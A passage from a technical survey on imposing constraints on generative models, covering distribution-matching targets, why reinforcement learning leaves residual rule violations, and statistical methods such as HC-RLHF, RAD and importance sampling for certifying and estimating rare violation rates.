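Distribution matching handles such a rule by choosing a different target. Let f(y) be 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise. Among all distributions with the required share, the closest to the base model is proportional to

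a(y) · exp(w · f(y)),

where the number w sets the share. For the biography model, moving from 7.4% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 12.5, so w is about 2.53. Khalifa and colleagues find w by reweighting samples from the base model until the weighted share reaches the target. As the required share approaches 100%, w grows without bound and the target approaches the filtered distribution.

Korbak and colleagues write that reward maximisation cannot define such constraints, since it scores one output at a time. With a KL penalty, however, it can reach the same target. If β = 1 and each biography about a woman receives a reward of w, the optimum is exactly this distribution, but the right w is difficult to find.

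In practice, training only partly met the constraints. When the share of women was the only constraint, it rose from 7.4% to 36.7%. In a test with four targets, science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% and art from 10.9% to 31.6%, both short of their 40% targets. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its 10% target, and business stayed near 10% as required.

### Calibrating generative models

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, extended the approach to other kinds of generative model and to many constraints at once. They propose two methods. CGM-reward estimates a weight w for each constraint from samples of the base model, then uses those weights as rewards in KL-penalised training. CGM-relax needs no such estimate. It minimises

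(actual share − required share)² + β · KL(π ‖ a),

with one squared term for each constraint. A small batch would make the squared term too large on average. For instance, batches of ten from a model with a true share of exactly 50% have an average squared gap of 0.025. The method therefore subtracts an estimate of this sampling error.

In simulations, CGM-reward worked well with fewer than ten constraints, but with more than 30 it usually failed because no reweighting of the sampled outputs met all the targets. CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints. Both methods worked less well on rare outputs. When the task was to halve the frequency of an output type, they removed 80–90% of the error if the type started at 1% of outputs, but only about half of it if the type started at 0.1%.

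Smith and colleagues then applied CGM-relax to three kinds of real model:

- **Proteins.** Two protein design models produced too few structures with beta strands, a common building block of natural proteins. With up to 99 constraints, training reduced the distance from the natural mix nearly fivefold for one model and about twofold for the other. More of the designs failed a plausibility test.
- **Animal pictures.** An image model drew lions in about 36% of its wildlife pictures, and foxes and wolves together in less than 7%. Training for equal shares of six animals cut the distance from an even mix from 0.306 to 0.101, on a scale from 0 to 1. But about 8% of the pictures then showed animals outside the wildlife class, and some blended several animals.
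- **Children's stories.** A language model with 9 billion parameters made the lawyer a woman in only 18% of stories about a lawyer. Training for equal numbers of men and women in each profession left less than a third of the imbalance that Khalifa and colleagues' method left, though the model moved further from the base model. Of six professions not used in training, four became more balanced and two less.

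CGM-reward did worse on the proteins and failed to correct the animal shares. On the stories, it did slightly better than Khalifa and colleagues' method at the same distance from the base model.

Neither method replaces training for a hard constraint. The theorem behind CGM-reward requires the target share to be strictly between the lowest and highest possible values, so it does not cover a rule that every output must obey. CGM-relax allows a target of 100%, but it squares the violation rate, so the penalty for a 1% rate is only 0.0001.

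### Bridging for continuous outputs

*Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a similar target for continuous outputs such as vehicle paths. It is not reinforcement learning, since it uses neither rewards nor a policy gradient. It starts from a pretrained diffusion or flow model, which turns noise into an output over many steps. The rule must be written as a smooth loss that is zero only for permitted outputs. At each step, the method predicts the finished output, computes the direction that would reduce the loss, and shifts the prediction that way. A small added network learns to use this direction through the model's ordinary training loss, while the pretrained model stays frozen. In a simulation of ten balls in a box, the rate of overlapping balls fell from 38.12% to 0.01% with a diffusion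 model and from 29.17% to 2.35% with a flow model. On real traffic scenes, the rate of driving off the road fell from 8.12% to 0.44%, and the collision rate from 0.39% to 0.27%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that some violations may remain.

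## Why training alone does not reach zero violations

Most of the trained models in the preceding sections still broke their rules some of the time. More data or longer training might have helped, but there are three separate reasons to expect some violations to remain:

- The softmax, the function that produces a language model's token probabilities, never gives exactly zero, so fine-tuning can't make any output impossible.
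- For some rules, no efficient model that writes token by token can match the filtered distribution.
- Training learns from violations, so the signal fades as they become rare.

Only the fading signal helps to predict how many violations will remain.

### The softmax never gives zero

At each step, a language model computes a number, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns these logits θ into probabilities:

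probability of token i = exp(θ_i) / (sum of exp(θ_j) over all tokens j).

The softmax uses an exponential, which is always positive, so every token and every sequence of tokens keeps some probability. Kim and colleagues conclude that no fine-tuning method, including PPO and DPO, can fully eliminate a sequence that the base model could produce. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) point out in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that this property is meant to keep a model from wrongly treating a possible text as impossible.

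The argument applies only to models with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) notes that proofs based on this property do not cover sparse output distributions, which can give some tokens zero probability.

Softmax keeps a forbidden token's probability above zero but sets no lower limit on it, so the probability can be too small to matter. If the forbidden token's logit is 69 below that of the favoured token, its probability is at most about 10⁻³⁰. A service that encountered this case a trillion times a day would wait about 10¹⁸ days for a violation. However, violations are negligible in practice only if their rate is tiny for whole outputs and for all the prompts in use. A one-in-a-million risk at each token adds up to about 1% over 10,000 tokens. The measured violation rates of trained models are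 far above 10⁻³⁰, and many are above 1%.

Some sampling methods turn small probabilities into exact zeros. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%. These methods guarantee compliance if they exclude the forbidden token wherever it would break the rule, but they don't always do so. If the top token has a probability of 94% and a forbidden token comes second with 2%, nucleus sampling at 95% keeps both.

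For rules about the whole output, truncation can increase violations. Suppose a passage of 30 tokens must contain "amazing", and at every step the model gives that word a probability of 10% and some other word a higher one. Ordinary sampling breaks the rule in 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of passages. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely word at each step, so it never picks "amazing" and breaks the rule every time.

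### The impossibility theorem

Kim and colleagues proved that for some combinations of base model and checker, no efficient token-by-token model can exactly match the filtered distribution. A model is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

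One such problem is satisfiability: given a logical formula, decide whether any assignment of true (1) and false (0) to its variables makes it true. For example, take the formula

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃).

The assignment 1, 1, 0 makes both parts true, while 0, 1, 0 makes the first part false. Checking an assignment is quick, but no known method quickly decides, for every long formula, whether a correct assignment exists.

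The proof builds a base model and a checker around this problem:

1. The base model writes a formula, a separator and a guess at an assignment. Every formula and every guess has a positive probability, including the wrong guesses.
2. The checker accepts the output if the guess makes the formula true.
3. The filtered distribution therefore contains every formula that has a solution, paired with its correct assignments. Formulas without a solution never appear.
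4. Suppose an efficient model had exactly this distribution. Anyone could then take a formula, add the separator, and multiply the model's next-token probabilities along that text. The product would be positive if the formula had a solution and zero if it had none.
5. This would be a fast test for satisfiability, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

The proof uses only the difference between zero and positive probabilities, so it establishes the stronger result that no efficient model has even the same set of possible outputs as the filtered distribution. A softmax alone would prevent this match because it gives every output a positive probability. By the theorem, an efficient model couldn't match the filtered distribution even if it could assign exact zeros.

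The theorem allows an efficient model to reach zero violations, but for the base model and checker in the proof, any such model must leave out some permitted outputs. A model that always writes the formula "x₁" and the assignment 1 complies perfectly. A more varied model could write only formulas in which every part contains at least one variable without a "not", then set all the variables to 1. It would also comply perfectly, but it would leave out "not x₁", which has the solution 0.

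The theorem also does not show that any particular rule is hard. Kim and colleagues give two cases in which an efficient model can match the filtered distribution. In the first, the rule fixes the opening words, so the model can continue from them. In the second, the rule is something like "include this word" and the base model is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the last few.

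With a more complex base model, even a simple rule can be hard to impose exactly. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) considered the rule that an output must have a given length. They constructed a model that writes a random true/false assignment for a formula with m variables. The model stops there if the assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise writes one more token. The share of outputs with the shorter length is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ. Computing this share exactly means counting all the satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether there is one.

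Pachet and Roy suggest that this difficulty is consistent with language models often missing a required line length by one syllable. But their proof concerns the hardest cases, in models constructed for the purpose, so it can't show that hardness causes an ordinary language model's errors. A model that leaves out "amazing", for example, certainly hasn't failed to solve a hard logical problem.

### Approximation and hidden working

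A close approximation would usually be enough, but Lin and colleagues, whose work inspired the theorem, proved that this can be hard too. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, some distributions have next-token probabilities that no efficient model can estimate to within any constant factor for every possible opening. This holds even with unlimited training data and computing time, unless the number of parameters grows faster than any fixed power of the text's length.

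The errors in this result might occur only after rare openings, where they would do little harm. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an example in which nearly every output is affected. Each document states a large number and its two prime factors. A program can easily produce such documents by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a token-by-token model has to write the product first and then find its factors. If factoring such numbers is as hard as cryptographers assume, then for long enough numbers every efficient token-by-token model is at a distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true distribution is also a filtered distribution, because a base model could write random numbers in all three places and a checker could test whether the last two are prime and multiply to the first.

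A model that writes hidden working before its visible answer can avoid the problem. It can choose the primes in that working, then write the product and the factors. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any efficiently checkable set of outputs, there is a model with hidden text that can produce exactly the outputs in that set. The impossibility theorem therefore limits models whose whole text is the output, but applies less directly to models that reason before they answer.

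### The signal fades as violations become rare

The fading signal affects simple rules as well as hard ones. Take a model with one adjustable logit θ, which breaks the rule with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The reward is 1 for compliance and 0 for a violation, so the expected reward is 1 − p. When θ changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p). A gradient step of size η therefore lowers θ by η · p(1 − p), which in turn lowers p by about

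η · p²(1 − p)².

For small p, this is close to η · p². One factor of p appears because violations affect the gradient only as often as they occur. The other appears because a given change in a logit changes a small probability in proportion to its size. If p falls by η · p² per step, 1/p rises by about η per step, so

1/p after t steps ≈ 1/p at the start + η · t.

The violation rate thus falls roughly as 1/t. With η = 1, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 900 steps, because 1/p has to rise from 100 to 1,000. Going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes about 9,000 steps, and reaching the harmless rate of 10⁻³⁰ would take about 10³⁰. Making the penalty for violations ten times larger would make every stage ten times faster, but each further tenfold reduction would still take ten times as long as the last. With a KL penalty, the rate would stop falling at the positive value derived earlier.

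Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this law holds more generally. They studied policies with a separate logit for each possible action, trained with exact gradients. For a single choice and a step size of 2/5, the gap between the best possible reward and the policy's expected reward after t steps is at most

5 / (c² · t),

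where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. For large t and step sizes up to 1, the gap is also at least

Δ² / (6t),

where Δ is the difference in reward between the best action and the second best. With one compliant and one violating output, Δ is 1 and the gap is the violation rate itself, so the rate can't fall faster than 1/t. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves a similar lower bound for any constant step size.

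Unlike the model in this setting, a real language model can break a rule in many unrelated ways, and each may need its own correction. Suppose there are 100 independent kinds of violation, each with its own logit and each occurring in 0.01% of outputs, for a total of about 1%. To reduce the total to 0.1%, training must reduce each kind to 0.001%, which takes about 90,000 steps instead of the 900 needed if there were only one kind. But a real model also shares parameters between situations, so learning to avoid one violation can make others rarer. The 1/t law therefore explains why progress slows, but it does not predict how long a particular training run will take.

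### What GRPO's normalisation changes

The derivation so far uses exact gradients, but GRPO estimates them from groups of sampled outputs. At a violation rate of 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 outputs contain a violation (1 − 0.999¹⁶). A batch of 64 prompts would contain about one such group, and the other 63 would have no effect on the reward part of the update.

GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of G outputs with k violations, each violation gets an advantage of −√((G − k)/k) and each compliant output gets +√(k/(G − k)). For the one-logit model, the average update to θ, before multiplying by η, works out as

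−√(k(G − k)) / G.

When violations are rare, almost every useful group contains exactly one, and the chance of such a group is about G · p. The average update is therefore about

G · p × √(G − 1) / G = p · √(G − 1)

downwards, compared with p for the exact gradient. GRPO lowers the violation rate faster by a factor of √(G − 1), which is about 3.9 for groups of 16. Since the update is still proportional to p, the 1/t law remains.

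Mroueh's analysis, which gives each violation a weight that grows as violations become rarer, treats the success rate as known exactly. That is a good approximation only if a typical group contains several violations. The average update is then √(p(1 − p)), and the violation rate falls roughly as 1/t². At a rate of 0.1%, this would take groups of several thousand outputs. The table gives the average number of steps at η = 1, leaving out clipping and the KL penalty:

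| Violation rate | Exact gradient | GRPO, groups of 16 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.1% | 900 | 240 | 43 |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,000 | 2,300 | 140 |

Individual runs would vary widely around these averages. When one of 16 outputs breaks the rule, it gets an advantage of −3.9 and the other 15 get +0.26 each, so the whole update depends on a single violation. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that updates are noisy in the reverse case, where successes are rare, because they rely on very few successes, often just one.

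Dynamic sampling, part of DAPO, discards groups whose outputs all receive the same reward and draws new ones, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes. This fills each batch with useful groups, but it doesn't make violations easier to find. At a violation rate of 0.1%, finding a group that contains a violation takes an average of 63 groups, or about 1,000 outputs.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero when its rewards vary little, even if the average reward is poor. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so such prompts still contribute very little compared with the rest. A prompt with a violation rate of 0.1% can therefore have almost no influence on training next to one with a rate of 50%.

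### Faster updates and their risks

In theory, other update rules can reduce p faster than the 1/t law. The natural policy gradient adjusts for the fact that the same change in a logit changes p less as p shrinks. In the one-logit model with exact gradients, it lowers θ by η at every step, so each tenfold reduction in p takes the same number of steps, about 2.3/η.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, show that this advantage can disappear when the gradient comes from the policy's own samples. With positive rewards, each sampled output becomes more probable, so the policy samples it more often, which raises its probability again. The policy can end up always producing a suboptimal output. They prove that a method either converges to the best policy with certainty, but no faster than about 1/t, or converges faster but has some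 chance of never reaching it.

The trade-off assumes that an output's reward doesn't show whether a better output exists. A pure yes-or-no reward does show this, because no output can score more than 1. The result therefore applies more clearly to training that also rewards quality.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied, also speeds up convergence with exact gradients. But Mei, Xiao and colleagues note that it changes the optimal policy. With one compliant output, one violating output and a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, the optimal policy breaks the rule in about 0.0045% of cases, however long training continues.

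### When compliance is rare at the start

The same problem occurs in reverse when the base model almost never obeys the rule. The "amazing" rule has an acceptance rate of 0.23%, so only 3.6% of groups of 16 (1 − 0.9977¹⁶) contain at least one compliant output. The other groups provide no training signal. In one experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), every output failed in about 90% of groups at the start of training.

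In the one-logit model, raising compliance from 0.23% to 50% takes about 450 exact-gradient steps at η = 1, and about 340 of them are needed just to reach 1%. Progress then speeds up because each gain produces more compliant outputs to learn from. The slow start is therefore temporary, whereas removing the last violations keeps getting slower. Starting from a compliance rate of one in a million, though, reaching 50% would take about a million steps.

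Training can take longer to reach full compliance when an alternative earns almost as much reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues simulated a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy initially chose the best action with 5% probability and the second best with 1%, it was close to the optimum after 100 training steps. When these probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 steps to leave it. Partial credit creates the same problem if near misses are common and full compliance is rare. For tasks with many steps, the survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes cases where the training time needed grows exponentially or faster.

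### Warm starts

A warm start raises the compliance rate before the main training begins. Kim and colleagues used the prompt "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'" to sample 10,000 passages, kept those that contained the word, and fine-tuned the model to write such passages without the prompt. Training towards the filtered distribution then had plenty of compliant samples from the start, and it did better throughout than training from the unmodified base model.

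Passages written with the prompt were also less varied than the filtered distribution and tended to use "amazing" near the beginning. The main training then had to correct this bias as well as raise compliance. A warm start therefore suits a method with an explicit target better than one that rewards compliance alone.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links too much supervised training to a collapse in the variety of the model's outputs during the reinforcement learning that follows. At the worst point of training, all rewards were identical in 85% of groups, which left the policy "effectively frozen". A warm start should therefore be long enough to produce some successes but short enough to keep the model's outputs varied.

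### Prompts that make rare failures common

When a model obeys a constraint almost every time, the useful prompts are the ones where it still fails. Developers can search for prompts that bring out rare behaviour, or start the model partway through a known failure.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested the second approach on mathematics problems. They sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and selected the 2,147 problems with one to seven wrong answers. They cut off one wrong answer to each selected problem at a point from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time. During training, the model continued from the problem and this partial answer, so nearly every group of 16 attempts contained both successes and failures.

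| Training data | Average accuracy on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6% |
| The 2,147 problems, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| The same problems, from faulty openings | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

Ordinary training on the selected problems barely improved the model, even though it still made mistakes on them. The researchers conclude that informative failures exist but are too hard to find by ordinary sampling.

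Suppose every violation of a hard constraint begins with the same opening, which the model writes in 0.2% of outputs, and half of those outputs go on to break the rule. The overall violation rate is then 0.1%. In the one-logit model with η = 1, training from the opening can reduce the rate there from 50% to 5% in about 25 steps. If the model still writes the opening equally often, the overall rate falls to 0.01%. Training from the original prompt takes about 9,000 steps to achieve the same reduction.

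The experiment measured accuracy in mathematics, so the benefit for hard constraints is still an extrapolation. The trained model recovered better from faulty openings but gained less from correct ones, because it was more likely to abandon good reasoning. Faulty openings became less useful as the model improved, but a second round with fresh ones brought further gains. The method can only start from observed failures, so it had no faulty openings to use for the 2,455 of 7,500 problems on which all 128 answers were correct.

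## Estimating and certifying the violation rate

Violations that are too rare to train on are also hard to measure. The simplest way to estimate a trained model's violation rate is to sample outputs, run the checker on each and count the failures. Suppose n independent outputs contain no violation. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls below 5% once np exceeds 3. With 95% confidence, the violation rate is therefore at most about 3/n.

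A test that tolerates one violation needs more outputs for the same bound:

| Rate to certify | Outputs needed with no violation | Outputs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Observing zero violations means little without the sample size. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. That result is compatible with a rate of about 0.1%, or a thousand cases per million runs.

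The exact version of this calculation is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies to harmful outputs. The paper's interval has both a lower and an upper limit, and splitting the 5% risk of error between them raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n when a test finds no violations.

To pass reliably, a model needs a violation rate far below the limit. If the limit is one in a million and the model's true rate is half that, a test of three million outputs will find no violations only 22% of the time. At a tenth of the limit, this rises to 74%. Developers also can't keep retraining and retesting until a model passes, because if 20 models each have a violation rate exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the permitted 5% error by the number of attempts corrects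 for this. For 20 attempts, the correction only doubles the bound, from 3/n to 6/n.

### What the count covers

The bound assumes independent outputs, but multiple answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose 0.2% of prompts always lead to a violation and the rest never do. A test with 1,000 random prompts has a 14% chance of including none of the 0.2%, however many answers are sampled for each prompt. If that happens, a developer who sampled 1,000 answers per prompt and treated the million outputs as independent would report a bound of three in a million, when the true rate is 0.2%.

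The violation rate also depends on the mix of prompts. *SCARCE* (2026) treats the share of adversarial users as an explicit assumption and estimates the violation rate per turn for the whole population. If 1% of users are adversarial and succeed 5% of the time, they add 0.05 percentage points to that rate, and doubling their share doubles this contribution.

The checker's errors also affect the count. If the checker misses a quarter of violations, the upper bound on the violation rate after a test that finds none rises from 3/n to 4/n.

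### How small rates add up

If an agent has a 0.1% probability of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability that it breaks the rule at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over 1,000 steps, the probability is about 63%. If violations cluster in a few runs, fewer runs contain one. Even without independence, the probability that a run contains a violation is at most the sum of the probabilities for its steps.

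To keep the risk of a 100-step run at 1%, the risk per step must be about 0.01%. Certifying that rate takes about 30,000 clean steps, or 300 clean runs. Testing complete runs is better because it doesn't require the steps to be independent.

More users lead to more violations, just as more steps do. At one violation per million outputs, a service with a billion outputs a day produces about a thousand violations a day. McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in use.

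### A test between training and release

Counting suits a yes-or-no rule. For a limit on average cost, the equivalent is a confidence bound on the mean, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds one to Safe RLHF. The method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic limit. If τ is the real limit, training requires (mean cost) + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ, and enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier.
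3. Sample an answer to each test prompt, score it with the cost model and compute an upper confidence bound on the mean cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at or below τ. Otherwise return "no solution found", in which case the developer can keep the base model.

The margin K in the second step makes the model more likely to pass the test. Training reuses its prompts, so costs on them tend to be lower than on new prompts. K is therefore larger than an ordinary confidence margin. It equals four times the margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the test set.

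The bound in the third step comes from Student's t-test:

mean + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on δ, the permitted failure rate. For δ = 10% and a large test set, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 8, the margin is about 0.16. A model with a mean of −0.2 would pass a limit of 0, and a model with a mean of −0.1 would not.

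The theorem states that the probability of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds τ is at most δ. The procedure can return such a model only if its computed upper bound falls below the true mean, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid.

The test guarantees that an unsafe model has at most a 10% chance of passing. This doesn't mean that 90% of the models that pass are safe. If training always produced models with violation rates just above the limit, up to 10% of them would pass, and all of those would be unsafe.

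### The assumptions behind the theorem

The t-test assumes that the average of the test costs is nearly normally distributed. This is reasonable for large samples unless rare outputs have enormous costs. Suppose an output costs 10,000 once in 5,000 times and −1 otherwise. The true mean is about +1, above a limit of 0. But if a sample of 4,000 test outputs misses the rare case, its mean is −1 and the model passes, so the test would wrongly pass this model about 45% of the time instead of 10%.

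Hoeffding's inequality does not assume normality, but it requires known bounds on the costs and gives a wider margin. For costs between −20 and 20, the margin in the earlier example would be 0.68 instead of 0.16.

The guarantee also applies to the cost model's scores, so it depends on how accurate that model is. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF, so a mean cost below zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. The guarantee holds only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

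For a hard constraint, a developer could keep the four steps and replace the cost with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The exact binomial bound would then hold without assuming normality. If 4,000 test prompts produced no violations, the developer could certify a violation rate of at most about 0.06% at 90% confidence.

### What the experiments support

To test the guarantee, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with τ = 0 and δ = 10%. Each run used 1,000 training examples drawn by resampling. None of the resulting models exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. By the formula for clean tests, 30 successes support an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate, barely enough to confirm the promised 10%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

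A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. The table shows whether the trained model met each limit on the separate data:

| Limit on mean cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Exceeded | Met |
| −12 | Exceeded | Met |

Each entry in the table comes from a single run, so the table can't establish a failure rate for either method. The results are consistent with the idea that a pessimistic limit leaves room for error, though a developer could also give Safe RLHF a stricter limit than the one it has to meet.

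Individual answers were less safe than the averages suggest. For each of three HC-RLHF models, the cost model scored 1–3% of answers above the harm threshold. At those rates, 100 independent answers would have a 63–95% chance of including at least one violation. Without using the cost model, GPT-4 judged answers from HC-RLHF's Llama model less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46% of 100 new prompts and more harmful on 29%.

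### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses this gap between the average and the individual answer. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the policy's entire distribution of costs with that of a reference model, here the model before reinforcement learning.

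The comparison uses quantiles. The 95% quantile of the cost, for example, is the level that 95% of outputs do not exceed. If every quantile of the policy's costs is at or below the reference model's, the policy is at least as unlikely as the reference to exceed any given cost. This relation is first-order stochastic dominance. RAD encourages it by requiring

average over q of w(q) · max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) ≥ κ,

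where Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) are the costs at quantile q for the two models, w(q) is a weight and κ is the required improvement. As in Safe RLHF, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the condition.

The condition includes only the quantiles where the policy improves on the reference, so meeting it does not prove dominance. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, while the policy has a cost of −15 in 90% of outputs and 50 in the rest. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which satisfies κ = 10 although a tenth of the outputs have become much worse. The mean cost is −8.5, so this policy would fail an ordinary limit of −10. Any policy that lowers the mean cost by κ also meets the equally weighted condition. Chittepu and colleagues report that the omitted part, where the policy is worse, typically approaches zero towards the end of training, but the condition doesn't ensure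 this.

RAD is more useful with unequal weights. It can put all the weight on the quantiles that determine conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outputs, such as the worst 1%. In the example, the policy would then fail, because its worst 10% of outputs show no improvement. CVaR can also bound the violation rate. If the worst 1% of outputs have an average cost of zero or less, at most 1% of all outputs can have a cost above zero.

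The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. The cost model judged the safety of answers to ordinary test prompts. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Method | Safe according to the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
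| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% | 20% |

Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected since that condition is weak. The CVaR version gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, but it had a higher average cost and scored lower on helpfulness. The exponential version scored about the same as Safe RLHF on helpfulness. The HarmBench results varied widely between training runs. RAD has no held-out safety test, so a developer who wants a certificate still has to count violations or bound the tail on new outputs.

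### Reading small probabilities from the model

Estimating a violation rate takes even more samples than bounding it. With n outputs and a violation rate of p, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100/p outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rate of one in a billion would require about 10¹¹ outputs.

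A rule that forbids a single token allows a shortcut, because the model assigns that token a probability at every step, whether or not it samples it. Adding these probabilities up to the token's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate of the violation rate. If the probability is one in a billion at each step of a 30-token passage, the estimate is three in 100 million, even though the token never appears. Yang and colleagues used this method to compute reference values, with a relative error of 0.74% for their rarest event on GPT-2. The method doesn't work for rules about meaning, where no single token determines whether the text breaks the rule.

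### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling works for any rule with a checker. It draws outputs from a second model that breaks the rule often, then corrects for the difference between the two models with importance weights, as distribution matching does in training. If the second model breaks the rule in 10% of outputs and each violation has a weight of 0.00001, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 100 violations, and the estimated violation rate is about 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

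In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the second model by shifting the original's internal activations towards harmful answers. According to Yang and colleagues, this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

Yang and colleagues instead retrain the weights to produce the rare event, with a KL penalty that keeps the retrained model close to the original. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, mostly the appearance of a particular token. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.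 That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not from one in 200 million.

Importance sampling fails when the second model rarely produces some kinds of violation that the original model produces. If one kind accounts for half of the violation probability but never appears in the sample, the estimate is too low by half, and the error can't be detected from the observed weights. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that weights that look stable don't guarantee an accurate estimate.

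### Running the fine-tuning backwards

Reichherzer and colleagues developed a method, ALE, for the case where fine-tuning has made a failure rare. It needs the token probabilities of the models before and after training, and combines them at each step:

log p_α = log p_before + α · (log p_before − log p_after) − a normalising constant.

At α = −1 this is the trained model, and at α = 0 it is the model before training. Values of α above zero reverse the effect of training, and failures become common.

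ALE first samples outputs at several values of α without checking them, and uses their KL divergence from the original model to choose a value before the failure rate levels off. It then checks one batch at that value to estimate the failure rate. The same batch gives the slope of the log failure rate, which equals the average rate at which the log-probability of the sampled failures rises with α. ALE uses this slope to extrapolate the log failure rate linearly back to the trained model.

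In the main example, a model had learned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or 12.1%. If the natural log of the failure rate fell by 1.7 per unit toward the trained model, which is 5.5 units away, the trained model's estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−1.7 × 5.5), or about one in 100,000.

The straight line has some basis in theory. If training reached the exact optimum for a fixed penalty and all outputs earned the same task reward, reversing the training for whole outputs would add λ/β to the log-odds of a violation for each unit of α. But ALE works token by token, so the line is only an approximation.

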